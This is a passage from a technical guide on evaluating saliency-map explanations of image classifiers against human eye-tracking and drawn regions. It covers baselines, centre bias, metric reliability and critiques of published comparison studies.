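A perfect score is usually out of reach because people don't agree perfectly with each other, so the human ceiling shows how high a score can reasonably go. Bylinskii and colleagues estimated this ceiling from 300 photographs that 39 people had each looked at freely for two seconds. They used one group of viewers to predict another of the same size, increased the size of both groups from one person to 19, and extended the trend to an unlimited number of viewers. They also scored one viewer against all the others, and scored several maps that use no information about the photograph.

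| Used as the map | AUC | Shuffled AUC | Correlation | NSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited other viewers | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 3.29 |
| One other viewer | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 1.65 |
| Central blob | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Fixations from another photograph | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Same value everywhere | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A blob reaches an AUC of 0.78 without analysing the image, only 0.02 below a real person's score. NSS separates the two much better, at 0.92 for the blob and 1.65 for the person. The table also shows that "human ceiling" can mean the score of one viewer or of a large crowd. One viewer's record is sparse and personal, while a large crowd averages out individual habits, so a paper has to state which it used.

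The protest team can estimate a ceiling from its ten coders by scoring each coder's region against the combined regions of the other nine and averaging the ten results. It should score the saliency map against the same groups of nine so that the map's score is comparable to the ceiling.

Bylinskii and colleagues express losses as a share of the distance between the ceiling and chance. The same idea gives a position on the scale:

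$$\text{position} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{chance}}$$

If the coders' ceiling is an IoU of 0.60, the map's 0.33 is 45% of the way from the random-cell score to that ceiling. With the central blob as the chance level, the same map scores −56%, because it overlaps the human reference less than the blob does. The choice of chance level therefore decides whether this map scores above or below chance, and the blob is the right choice for any claim that the map follows the content of the photograph.

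By the same standard, Grad-CAM matched the regions people unblurred in Das and colleagues' study better than random but much worse than a central blob did. The Grad-CAM and central-blob results may not cover exactly the same questions and images.

### Removing the pull towards the centre

Photographers put their subjects in the middle, and people in laboratories tend to look at the middle of a screen whatever it shows. Ordinary AUC draws $b$ from anywhere in the image that people didn't look, much of which is empty border, so a map can raise its score just by giving the centre high values. Shuffled AUC corrects for this by drawing $b$ from places where people looked in other images. Most of those places are also near the centre, so giving the centre high values in every image doesn't raise a map's score.

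Suppose 60% of the fixations from other photographs fall inside the central blob on the grid. The blob also contains 12 of the 20 fixations on this photograph, which is 60%, so it doesn't separate the two groups and its score falls from 0.75 to 0.50. Suppose too that 25% of the other photographs' fixations fall on the saliency map's hottest 20 cells and another 25% on the next 20. The map's score then falls from 0.83 to 0.71, so only part of its apparent success was due to the centre.

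The correction gives little credit to a map that correctly marks the placards when they really are in the middle and everyone looks at them. Rahman and Bruce (2015), in *Visual Saliency Prediction and Evaluation across Different Perceptual Tasks*, point out that shuffled AUC also favours maps that tend to mark the periphery. They tested 12 gaze-prediction algorithms on people looking around freely. The algorithm with the best ordinary AUC, at 0.786, came joint ninth on shuffled AUC. The one with the best shuffled AUC, at 0.645, came ninth on ordinary AUC, and its maps had higher values than average towards the edges.

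Rahman and Bruce instead correct the maps and leave the score unchanged. At each pixel position, they replace each image's value with its rank among the values from all the images in the collection. If an algorithm always gives the centre high values, a central pixel now gets a high value only in images where its original value was higher than usual. After this step, ordinary and shuffled AUC gave very similar results. The method requires maps for a whole collection, which most teams already have.

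Information gain makes the comparison with the centre explicit. It treats the map $M$ and a central blob $B$ as probabilities of a fixation and measures how much better the map predicts where people looked:

$$\text{IG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log_2 M(x_i) - \log_2 B(x_i)\big]$$

If the map gives a fixated cell a probability of 4% and the blob gives it 1%, the gain there is two bits. Software adds a tiny constant to each probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, but the score still falls sharply when people fixate cells with a probability near zero. One viewer's fixations, used to predict the other viewers', scored −8.49 bits per fixation because that person hadn't looked everywhere the others did. Most saliency maps aren't probabilities, and many have large areas of zero, so information gain suits them poorly without further processing.

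The protest team can also use shuffling for drawn regions, by scoring each map against the coders' region for its own photograph and then against their regions for other photographs. If the two average scores are about the same, the maps match the coders' general habits rather than what they circled in each photograph. Linsley and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between players' maps for the same image and for different images.

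### When two scores disagree

The grid map and the central blob can come out in either order.

| Score | Saliency map | Central blob |
|---|---|---|
| IoU, hottest 20 cells | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| IoU, threshold at 20% of maximum | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Correlation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| NSS | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Shuffled AUC | 0.71 | 0.50 |

More of the blob's hottest cells are inside the coders' region. The saliency map has moderate heat on eight more cells of that region, which AUC counts but IoU leaves out at the higher threshold. The blob here is flat, and one that faded towards its edges, as most do in practice, could get a different AUC. NSS and correlation agree because they are closely related calculations. Bylinskii and colleagues found that these two scores also ranked real gaze-prediction models almost identically, while shuffled AUC ranked them quite differently.

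Zhang and colleagues found that two versions of their explanation method changed rank when scored differently. The contrastive version subtracts, for example, the map for "not an elephant" from the plain version's map for "elephant", leaving only what distinguishes the animal. With the same network design, GoogleNet, the contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, and the plain version scored 79.3%. They then drew a box around the highlighted area of each map and counted an error if its IoU with the object's true box was below 0.5. The contrastive version failed on 57.0% of images and the plain one on 38.7%. The second test used different photographs, dominated by one large object, so the change of score may not explain the whole reversal. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to contrastive maps usually marking only the most distinctive part of an object, which helps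 with pointing but not with drawing a box around the whole object.

Both results are valid. A team should use the pointing game to check whether the coders would accept the map's strongest evidence, or IoU with both coverage scores to check whether the map covers what they circled. The team has to choose before it sees the results, because with six scores and five explanation methods, almost any method can come first on at least one score.

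### Testing the scores themselves

Psychologists who design questionnaires also have to measure something they can't observe directly. They ask whether a test is reliable (it gives consistent results) and valid (it measures what it is supposed to). A test has to be reliable to be valid, but reliability isn't enough, because a test can consistently measure the wrong thing.

Tomsett and colleagues brought these ideas to saliency maps by treating each image as a judge who ranks the explanation methods. If a score is reliable, the judges should agree. Krippendorff's alpha measures this as

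$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement they observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image produces the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random. For the faithfulness scores they tested on 10,000 small images, the highest alpha was 0.48, well below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as a minimum. The average for each method was still very precise, because there were so many images. A low alpha means that the average winner may lose on the next photograph.

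Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the approach to a different family of scores. They arranged photographs in 2 × 2 mosaics, with two images of a target class and two of other classes, and computed maps for the target. They counted heat on the target-class images as correct and heat on the others as false. Their "precision" is the share of positive heat that falls on the target-class images, much like saliency coverage with graded values. The reference is each photograph's label, so nobody had to draw regions, but the results don't directly show how reliable scores against human-drawn regions are.

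For eight explanation methods on ResNet50, a widely used network, the alpha of precision was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars, 0.71 for mosaics from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and only 0.25 for mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog. With VGG11, an older and smaller network, it never reached 0.6. A score's reliability therefore depends on the model and the images, and a team can't assume that the reliability reported in another paper applies to its own work. The ranking of the methods also changed with the network. LIME had the best average precision on ImageNet with ResNet50 but only the fifth best with VGG11.

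Fresz and colleagues also checked whether the methods scored poorly on the same images, and mostly they didn't. For the cats and cars, the highest correlation between two methods' scores was 0.54, and most were close to zero. For the mountain dogs, some pairs of methods had correlations close to 1, probably because they failed on the same images.

The scores usually ranked the methods differently, and no method did well on all of them. B-cos networks, which have explanations built into their design, had high precision but a specificity close to zero. Specificity measures how much of the heat on the mosaic's other images is negative, meaning evidence against the target, and B-cos maps contain hardly any negative heat.

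Fresz and colleagues conclude that their scores are reliable in most cases, but a reliable score may still not measure how well a map matches the reference. Among the four methods that produce negative values, the highest alphas with ResNet50 were for the mountain dogs, at 0.98 for sensitivity and 0.96 for specificity. Yet they had built this set to be so difficult that the scores should be close to random. The alphas were probably high because the methods differ in how much negative heat they produce, whatever the image, and the scores consistently reflect that difference.

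They mention two other ways to get a high score without a good explanation. The first is to mark a single pixel in the right image, which gives perfect precision. This also works against human regions if the team chooses the wrong score. On the grid, one cell inside the coders' region gets a saliency coverage of 1.0 and a hit in the pointing game, but an IoU of only 0.05. The second way involves a background that appears in every image of one class and nowhere else. A classifier that relies on this background will get high scores, because the background lies in the correct part of the mosaic. The coders' drawings are the better reference in this case, since a map that marks the background would miss the region they circled.

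## Recording where coders look while they label images

The regions that coders circle depend on what they believe mattered to them. An eye tracker records where they look while they are still choosing a label, before anyone asks them to explain it. It also records many fixations that are unrelated to the label, and the protest team has to make several processing choices to turn the recording into a map. *Attention and political choice* (Jenke and Sullivan 2025), an introduction to eye tracking for political scientists, explains the software's preset choices, which researchers need to understand to draw correct inferences. It also provides templates for preregistering a study's design.

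### Coders, task and calibration

The team should record the coders whose labels trained the classifier, using the same written instructions. If those coders have left, the team can train new ones and check that their labels agree with the original coders' labels before recording their eye movements. The photographs should be new to the coders. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which people who saw a scene again made fewer, longer fixations and spent less time on its meaningful parts.

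Their own experiment is a good model for the protest team because participants labelled photographs while an eye tracker ran. Twenty-five people sorted 60 photographs into six categories by pressing keys, and each photograph stayed on the screen until the participant answered. The team should likewise use its real labels and remove each photograph once the coder has decided.

Müller and colleagues expect coders to make very few fixations when choosing between only two categories, such as "protest" and "no protest", because the choice may be so easy. The comparison may still work, because when they kept only the first fixation on each photograph, the average overlap with Grad-CAM hardly changed (a Dice score of 0.26 instead of 0.24). Response keys can also complicate the recording, since it includes where coders look while trying to remember which key means "protest". Qi, Zheng and colleagues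 (2024), in *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, had 62 people name the object in each picture aloud instead of pressing a key, and a microphone recorded when they spoke.

Before the first photograph, the coder calibrates the eye tracker by looking at a series of dots in known positions, so that the software can match the camera's picture of the eye to places on the screen. Qi and colleagues used nine dots, checked the tracker before every picture, and recalibrated whenever the error exceeded one degree of visual angle. At their viewing distance of 60 cm, one degree covers about a centimetre of the screen.

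The position of the checking dot matters too, because the coder's eyes are still on it when the photograph appears. Müller and colleagues therefore discarded the first fixation of every trial. Qi and colleagues made people look at a cross near the top left corner of the screen before showing the picture on the right, so people chose where in the picture to look first.

### From eye positions to one map

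A laboratory eye tracker records the position of the eye about a thousand times a second. Software groups positions that stay close together into fixations and sets aside the fast jumps between them. Müller and colleagues dropped fixations shorter than 180 milliseconds, reasoning that people use these to orient themselves in a scene and not to identify what is there. They concede that this may have removed glances at the context, which is a real drawback when studying whether coders use the background.

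The next step turns the remaining fixations into a heat map. Write $x_{nf}$ for the position of coder $n$'s fixation $f$, $d_{nf}$ for its duration, and $K$ for a smooth spot that is brightest at its centre. The heat at a point $p$ is

$$G(p) = \sum_n \sum_f d_{nf}\,K(p - x_{nf})$$

Müller and colleagues weight fixations by duration, so if a coder looks at a placard for 400 milliseconds and at a distant face for 200, the placard's spot on the map is twice as bright. Qi and colleagues count every fixation once. Weighting by duration makes sense if people look longer at what matters more, but they also look longer at lettering that is hard to read. The team can compute both versions and report whether its conclusion depends on the choice.

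The width of the spot determines how much detail the map shows. In Müller and colleagues' maps, the spot's brightness fell from 1 at the fixation to 1/58 at a distance of 58 pixels, on photographs 1,024 pixels wide. Each cell of the Grad-CAM grid in the same study spanned about 73 pixels, so the two maps were similarly detailed. A spot narrower than the tracker's error would make the map look more precise than the recording is.

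The formula also adds up heat across coders. When each photograph stays on screen until the coder answers, slower coders count for more because they contribute more fixations. Müller and colleagues repeated their analysis with every participant weighted equally, and the overlap between spontaneous gaze and Grad-CAM rose only from 0.24 to 0.25.

Pooling is necessary because individual coders' maps agree poorly. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, recorded 49 students who looked at the same 200 photographs, 27 of them doing one task and 22 another. Within each task, the rank correlation between two students' maps of the same photograph averaged only 0.272 and 0.248. A formula from questionnaire research, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates how well the pooled maps of two separate groups of $n$ people would agree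 if individuals agree at $r$:

$$R_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

With $r$ = 0.27, this gives 0.65 for groups of five, 0.79 for groups of ten and 0.90 for groups of 25. Ten coders may be enough for drawn regions, but 25 is safer for gaze. The team should then check the estimate by splitting its coders in half and correlating the two pooled maps for each photograph. If the two maps correlate poorly, the photograph has no stable human reference, and a saliency map shouldn't be marked down for failing to match the coders.

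Each of these settings belongs in the published paper. *Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking (2023 edition)* lists the minimum that a study should report. Dunn, Alexander and colleagues (2023) agreed on the list over three years, in a process open to eye-tracking researchers everywhere.

### Laboratory trackers and webcams

Laboratory trackers like the one Müller and colleagues used film the eye in infrared light, with the participant's chin on a rest. Webcams are less precise, but they let people take part at home. LSE's *How eye tracking technology can illuminate political choices* (2025) recommends them as a way to cut costs and reach more participants.

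In *Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026), 2,993 US adults each looked at 16 to 28 news photographs from a set of 83, for five seconds each, while software estimated their gaze from their own webcams about 40 times a second. The median error was 3.72 degrees, compared with 0.76 degrees in a laboratory dataset. On a picture 30 degrees wide, those errors are 12% and 2.5% of the width. If a placard takes up a tenth of a photograph, webcam data often can't show whether the coder looked at it or at the face beside it. Both error figures compare each viewer's average gaze position with everyone else's, so they include some real differences in where people look.

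Webcams also distort fixation durations. The average webcam fixation in the study lasted 122 milliseconds, measured from its first gaze estimate to its last. A team that copied the 180-millisecond minimum from Müller and colleagues would discard a fixation of average length.

Sirotkina used the recordings to test gaze-prediction maps. The scores show how much information a webcam recording contains about a photograph's content, which matters for any map that researchers compare with such a recording. They don't show how well Grad-CAM or any other explanation method works, because the study didn't test explanations of classifiers. The scores below are AUCs, with shuffled AUC in the centre-corrected column.

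| Used as the map | News photographs, webcam | The same, centre-corrected | Natural scenes, laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central blob | 0.715 | 0.502 | 0.828 |
| DeepGazeIIE (network) | 0.692 | 0.534 | 0.905 |
| UNISAL (network) | 0.681 | 0.543 | 0.878 |
| Other viewers of the image | 0.735 | 0.547 | 0.912 |

On the webcam recordings, a central blob that ignores the photograph beat all six prediction models that Sirotkina tested, of which DeepGazeIIE had the best raw score. After correction for centre bias, the blob fell to chance and every model beat it, with UNISAL scoring highest. On the laboratory recordings, the networks beat the blob without correction, although DeepGazeIIE's score of 0.905 is inflated because it was trained on that dataset.

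The blob kept its lead even among the tenth of viewers whom the webcams recorded most precisely, so poor recording isn't the whole reason for its success. Sirotkina therefore attributes the result to how people look at news on their own screens. Whatever the cause, the corrected column shows that even a map made from other people's gaze ranks fewer than five more pairs in 100 correctly than the blob does. A saliency map's advantage over the blob would have to fall within that narrow range, and a team with 25 coders would struggle to detect it. For a comparison with a classifier, a few coders in a laboratory are more useful than hundreds at home.

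### How the task and the photograph change the match

Müller and colleagues studied how much the result of such a comparison depends on the people's task and the kind of picture. Of their six categories, lighthouses and windmills depend on one object, offices and dining rooms on an arrangement of objects, and deserts and wheat fields on the look of the whole scene. The participants went through all the photographs three times. In the first round they only chose a category (spontaneous gaze). In the second they also looked deliberately at the areas most relevant to their choice (gaze-pointing), and in the third they outlined the relevant area with the mouse.

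The researchers computed Grad-CAM maps from ResNet-152, a classifier they had trained on 365 kinds of scene. They kept the highest-valued 5% of every map, human or computed, and measured the overlap with the Dice coefficient. They also correlated the full maps.

| Comparison | Dice, objects | Dice, indoor scenes | Dice, landscapes | Correlation, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous gaze and Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
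| Gaze-pointing and Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Drawing and Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Spontaneous gaze and gaze-pointing | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

Two random regions that each cover 5% of an image would have a Dice score of about 0.05, so for landscapes the drawings matched Grad-CAM no better than chance. The spontaneous gaze score of 0.13 is somewhat higher, but Müller and colleagues give no score for a central blob to compare it with, and they note that neither of their measures corrects for people's tendency to look at the middle of an image.

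With the same classifier and explanation method, Dice scores thus ranged from 0.06 to 0.53, depending on the images and the task people were given. The protest team can therefore learn very little about street scenes from a score of 0.5 reported for photographs of single objects. The results also depend on the measure. When Müller and colleagues correlated the full maps, the type of image made no clear difference to the match with Grad-CAM, and drawings matched better than gaze for all three types.

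Some mismatches came from the participants, who looked at boats in the lighthouse pictures, while Grad-CAM did not highlight boats as long as the lighthouse stood by the sea. Others came from the classifier or its map. Grad-CAM tended to mark the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill, while people looked at the more distinctive top, and it missed a lighthouse in the snow entirely.

Drawing agrees best with Grad-CAM for objects, but Müller and colleagues warn that choosing it as the human reference for that reason is circular when the agreement is what the researchers set out to test. They recommend looking at how consistent people are with one another instead. The 25 drawings of an indoor scene together covered 73.7% of the picture on average, compared with 18.5% for spontaneous gaze, because some people outlined a computer screen and others nearly the whole room. Müller and colleagues therefore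 suggest drawing when everyone can see which area is relevant, and eye tracking when that is a matter of opinion. Protest photographs probably include both cases.

Gaze-pointing, where people are told to look at what is relevant, gave nearly the same maps as spontaneous gaze, which suggests that the team needn't give coders that instruction. But the rounds were always in the same order, so people may have returned to places they had found the first time.

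Asking for an explanation changes gaze much more. After Qi and colleagues' participants had named the objects in all 160 pictures, they saw each picture again with its label and typed an explanation for someone who had never encountered that kind of object, such as a very young child. They looked over a wider area while explaining than while naming. How widely a person looked while explaining was not significantly related to how widely that person had looked while naming.

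Qi and colleagues compared both sets of gaze maps with saliency maps for ResNet-50, made with Grad-CAM, RISE, and a version of RISE that corrects for uneven coverage by its random masks. All three types of saliency map resembled people's gaze during explanation more closely than their gaze during classification, and the match was best for the people who explored most. Qi and colleagues infer that saliency maps mark everything relevant to the classifier's decision, much as people do when they explain. Explorers also made more fixations, which may contribute to the match because a wide, dense gaze map is more likely to overlap with a saliency map that is itself spread out.

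They also used the outline of the object as a baseline. It matched the explorers' gaze during explanation better than Grad-CAM did and about as well as RISE. Only the corrected version of RISE did better. A team that tested Grad-CAM without this baseline might have reported a respectable similarity and not noticed that the object's outline matches better.

Christian and colleagues varied the task differently, asking one group of students to describe each photograph and another to say what a person in it was paying attention to. The two groups' average gaze maps correlated at 0.658. Differences between the individuals could explain some of the gap, but by the Spearman–Brown formula, the maps of two such groups doing the same task should correlate at about 0.9. The question people had in mind evidently changed where they looked, so the protest team can't treat the gaze of people describing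 its photographs as the gaze of people coding them.

The study compared the students with four vision-language models, which write captions for pictures. It used the models' attention weights, the numbers that set how much a model draws on each of 196 patches of the picture as it writes a word. These weights are part of the model itself, not the output of an explanation method like Grad-CAM. The best model reached 89% of the human ceiling, the average agreement between two individual students. Yet its attention was almost perfectly even, covering the equivalent of 195 of the 196 patches, while the students concentrated on about 18 in one task and 26 in the other.

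Rank correlation considers only the order of the patches, so a model that gives the patch with a face 0.52% of its attention and every other patch 0.51% gets the same credit as one that gives the face nearly everything. Models with a different text-writing component had more concentrated attention but reached only 47% to 74% of the ceiling. A team that uses rank correlation should therefore also report how concentrated each map is.

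### Looking at a region and relying on it

A bright spot on a placard in the coders' gaze map shows that they looked at the placard, but they may have chosen the photograph's label before looking there. People can grasp the general character of a scene at a glance, and Müller and colleagues note that this requires no eye movements. A coder can see the crowd in peripheral vision and then read a placard out of curiosity. Coders can also fixate on a spot where they expected to find something that wasn't there.

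A gaze map also can't show what information people used from the places they looked at. Müller and colleagues point out that classifiers tend to rely on an object's texture and people on its shape, so a gaze map and a saliency map can mark the same object even though the person and the classifier used different information.

In visual question answering, where people answer questions about pictures, differences in gaze sometimes help to explain differences in answers. Hindennach, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Explaining Disagreement in Visual Question Answering Using Eye Tracking*, used gaze recordings from 49 annotators, three for each of 3,990 question-picture pairs. For one picture, annotators had to name the profession of the man on the right. One who looked at his white collar answered "priest", and another who looked at a drum behind him answered "drummer". A dataset that keeps only the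 majority answer omits the reason for at least one of these answers.

Such clear cases were uncommon. The three annotators all gave different answers for 702 pairs, and Hindennach and colleagues judged that where people had looked explained the disagreement in 45 of them (6%). Many of the other answers were synonyms or misspellings. Some annotators also looked at different things but gave the same answer. The 45 cases may reflect confirmation bias, because the researchers picked them out by eye with the answers in front of them. It is also uncertain whether people looked before they decided on an answer, since a person who had already thought of "drummer" might look at the drum to make sure.

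The protest team should keep the gaze data of coders who chose "protest" separate from that of coders who didn't, and compare the saliency map for "protest" with the first group's gaze. Qi and colleagues excluded trials with wrong answers. That is reasonable for pictures of zebras and sofas, but when coders disagree about a borderline protest photograph, the minority may have noticed something real.

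Hindennach and colleagues also offer a score for comparing coders that suits small objects. For each outlined object, it takes the smaller of the two coders' shares of fixations, and it adds these up. If one coder spends 60% of fixations on placards and 30% on faces, and another spends 20% and 70%, the score is 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50. Pixel correlation can miss a small but important difference, such as when only one coder glances at a child in the background. The object score leaves out anything nobody outlined, as it did with the drum.

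To find out what coders relied on, the team has to add something to the gaze recording.

- Verbal reasons are cheap. The team should collect them in a second round, because people who have to explain look around more. Some reasons won't correspond to any region. In Qi and colleagues' study, people who kept their eyes on the object tended to explain it with related concepts, and those who explored described more of what was visible.
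- Drawn regions help to separate distraction from evidence. Müller and colleagues' participants looked at boats near lighthouses but left them out of their drawings. They also looked at people in offices and did include them, so they apparently considered them relevant. In deserts the mismatch ran the other way, as some outlined all the sand although they had hardly looked at it. People may not know what they used, however, so a drawing is still only their opinion.
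- Masking a region and asking for the label again is the strongest of the three, because it changes what coders can see and measures the effect.

Suppose 18 of 20 coders label a photograph as a protest. The team then blurs the placards and shows the photograph to 20 new coders, and only 9 choose "protest". When the team instead blurs an equally large patch of pavement, 17 of another 20 do. Losing the placards therefore changed about eight labels in 20 beyond the effect of blurring alone. Each version needs new coders because anyone who has seen the original will remember it. Blurring is better than a black box because a black rectangle above a crowd still looks like a placard.

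If the label stays the same when the placards are blurred, the coders may still have used the placards in the original image, because the crowd alone could be enough evidence for the label. The team can check by showing the placards alone, much as Das and colleagues showed partly sharpened pictures to new people.

### Whose gaze counts

The coders' gaze is the right reference for a claim about how the coders label photographs, but other claims require recording other people's gaze. Müller and colleagues note that in some applications a classifier should resemble experts, and that a close match between people and a classifier may only mean that both are wrong about what is relevant. To say that a map marks what "people" look at, the protest team has to know how much people differ in where they look.

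Sirotkina's study is the largest test of this so far. It combines the webcam sample with seven public datasets that record who the viewers were, covering 27,384 people aged 3 to 95. The groups looked at much the same places. In the comparisons by age, race and political position, the shares of fixations in the top-ranked quarter of DeepGazeIIE's map were within 7% of each other. A map built from one group's gaze predicted where that group looked only slightly better than a map built from everyone's gaze.

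The groups differed more in how long they spent on each fixation.

| Sample | Groups compared | Difference in time per fixation |
|---|---|---|
| Museum visitors | 75 and older against 19 to 34 | +22.5% |
| Museum visitors | 3 to 6 against 19 to 34 | +18.5% |
| Webcam, all news | 55 and older against 18 to 34 | +5.8% |
| Webcam, all news | Black against White viewers | +12.0% |
| Students watching videos | Black against White viewers | +11.6% |
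| Webcam, all news | Lower against upper income | +7.7% |
| Webcam, four political topics | Leaning Republican against leaning Democratic | +19.8% |

The museum figures are the most reliable. The gap for the oldest visitors was still 18% among those who wore no glasses and whose calibration was accurate to within one degree. The webcam figures are less reliable because their "time per fixation" runs from the start of one fixation to the start of the next, so it includes any time between the two. When Sirotkina timed each fixation from its first gaze estimate to its last, the differences by age and race were −1.7% and −0.9%. The student result is based on 29 Black participants, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 22.5%. The political gap shrinks to 2% on the photographs about immigration alone. Sirotkina didn't correct any of the results for the number of comparisons.

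Sirotkina calls these differences a bias of the gaze-prediction models, and a simulation in the study gives the term some support. The simulation cut every viewing off at 1.7 seconds, about as long as people look at a post in a phone's news feed, and the groups with longer fixations reached 8% to 17% fewer of the five places that the map ranked highest. "Omission" might be a better word, though, since such a map ranks places and doesn't predict how long anyone will look at them.

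The similarity in where people look is reassuring for the protest team, because a gaze map that counts every fixation once should depend less on who the coders are. Weighting fixations by duration makes the map depend more on the coders, especially if they can take as long as they like. With a fixed viewing time, the effect largely cancels out. The oldest museum visitors made 17% fewer fixations than young adults, but each lasted about 22.5% longer, so their total looking time was about 1.02 times that of young adults (1.225 × 0.83).

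Viewers generally look at the same places, but text is an exception, and the one that matters most for placards. In the museum, children aged 3 to 6 spent 6.4% of their fixation time on text, compared with 21.6% for young adults, which is expected because most children that age can't read. Among adults viewing the news photographs, Sirotkina found that people with lower incomes were 29% less likely to look at any text than people with upper incomes, and that Black viewers were 17% less likely than White viewers. These viewers were looking freely, but coders may all look for placards if their instructions mention them. The team can check this by computing the share of fixations on placards for each group of coders before pooling the groups.

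## Street scenes and chest X-rays: three comparisons examined

Three studies that compared saliency maps with a human reference reached very different conclusions. *Decoding human safety perception with eye-tracking systems, street view images* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the gaze of people judging how safe streets look. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) used the gaze of radiologists. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) used outlines that radiologists drew.

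| | Kang and colleagues | Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues | Saporta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | Gaze of 127 passers-by | Gaze of five radiologists | Outlines by two radiologists |
| Scores | L2 loss, LPIPS, cosine | Correlation and AUC, plain and shuffled | IoU and pointing game |
| Chance level | None | Lung outline, average gaze map | None |
| Human ceiling | None | One radiologist against four others | Three other radiologists |
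| Conclusion | The two best-matching methods may be more trustworthy | Grad-CAM can match gaze as well as another radiologist does | All seven methods locate findings worse than radiologists |

### Street scenes in Helsingborg

Kang and colleagues asked passers-by at four places in Helsingborg, Sweden, to look at ten pairs of street photographs and choose the safer-looking street in each pair, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The model had learned from an earlier survey of more than 2,000 Stockholm residents. A mismatch between gaze and saliency map could therefore come from a difference between the two groups of people, even if the map is faithful to the model.

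A typical gaze map pools only about six viewers, because each of the study's 300 photographs appeared in 5.8 comparisons on average. If these viewers agreed as weakly as the students in Christian and colleagues' study, maps from two groups of six would correlate at only about 0.69. Each map also mixes viewers who chose that street as the safer one with viewers who rejected it.

The researchers then computed saliency maps with seven explanation methods and compared them with the gaze maps in three ways. L2 loss measures the difference between two maps pixel by pixel. LPIPS estimates how alike two pictures look by comparing the features that an image-recognition network extracts from each. For the third score, software finds up to 150 kinds of object in the photographs, such as cars and trees, and measures how much heat each kind receives on each map. The score is the cosine similarity of the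 two resulting lists, which is 1 if the objects share the heat in the same proportions on both maps and 0 if no kind of object receives heat on both.

| Explanation method | L2 loss (lower is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) | Cosine (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGrad-CAM | 0.3285 | 0.5739 | 0.0161 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.3512 | 0.5478 | 0.0143 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.4232 | 0.5855 | 0.0132 |
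| Grad-CAM | 0.4357 | 0.5896 | 0.0130 |
| HiResCAM | 0.4386 | 0.5688 | 0.0127 |
| Score-CAM | 0.4631 | 0.5806 | 0.0100 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.4998 | 0.5891 | 0.0100 |

XGrad-CAM and Eigen-CAM are the top two methods on L2 loss and cosine. On LPIPS, Eigen-CAM ranks first and XGrad-CAM third. Kang and colleagues conclude that, if gaze is the benchmark for perceived safety, these two methods "might be more trustworthy" in future applications. They also warn that the methods may perform differently elsewhere and urge caution in using the maps for urban planning.

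The table ranks the methods but doesn't show that any of them comes close to human gaze. The paper gives no chance level or human ceiling, even in the appendix, and the table has no confidence intervals. The best and worst LPIPS scores differ by only 0.042, and a blob at the centre of the image might score just as well. The team could have calculated both baselines from its existing recordings. The average gaze map of the other 299 photographs would give a chance level, and comparing half of a photograph's viewers with the other half would give a rough ceiling.

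The cosines are low enough to need explaining. They correspond to angles of 89.1 to 89.4 degrees, where 90 degrees means that the two maps have no heated object in common. Even a featureless map should score much higher, because both maps cover the same photograph. For example, if the gaze map gives the sky, the road and a car average heats of 20, 60 and 100, and a featureless map gives each of them 60, the cosine between the two maps is 0.88.

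At face value, all seven methods did far worse than a map with no information. This is hard to reconcile with the article's examples, in which Eigen-CAM marks the vehicles people looked at, along with others nearby. The published figures may have been rescaled in a way the article doesn't mention. L2 loss has a similar problem. The article states that the score stays between 0 and 1, but the appendix's formula adds up squared differences over all pixels without dividing by the number of pixels, which wouldn't keep it in that range. Until somebody explains these discrepancies, the cosines are weak evidence for any ranking.

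### A saliency map that ignores the label

Even a close match with gaze wouldn't make Eigen-CAM a trustworthy explanation of a safety score, because its map doesn't depend on the score. Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, introduced the method. They take the outputs of the last convolutional layer, which can be written as a matrix $A$ with one row for each cell of the grid and one column for each feature map, and factorise it:

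$$A = U\Sigma V^{T} \qquad\qquad L = A\,v_1$$

The first column of $V$, $v_1$, contains one weight for each feature map. These weights produce the combination of feature maps with the largest sum of squared activations across the grid. Grad-CAM also weights the feature maps, but it gets the weights from the derivative of the label's score, $y^c$. Eigen-CAM's formula uses neither $y^c$ nor the layers that turn the feature maps into a prediction.

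Suppose a street photograph has four cells. One feature map responds to vehicles, with values of 5, 5, 0 and 0, and another responds to trees, with values of 0, 0, 2 and 2. The vehicle map has more activation, so Eigen-CAM gives it a weight of 1 and the tree map a weight of 0, and the resulting heatmap marks only the vehicles. Now suppose the network's final layer computes the safety score from trees alone. Grad-CAM would mark the trees, but Eigen-CAM would still mark the vehicles. Kang and colleagues found that people looked a lot at cars, vans and buses, so in this example Eigen-CAM would match human gaze better than Grad-CAM, even though it marks objects that don't affect the score.

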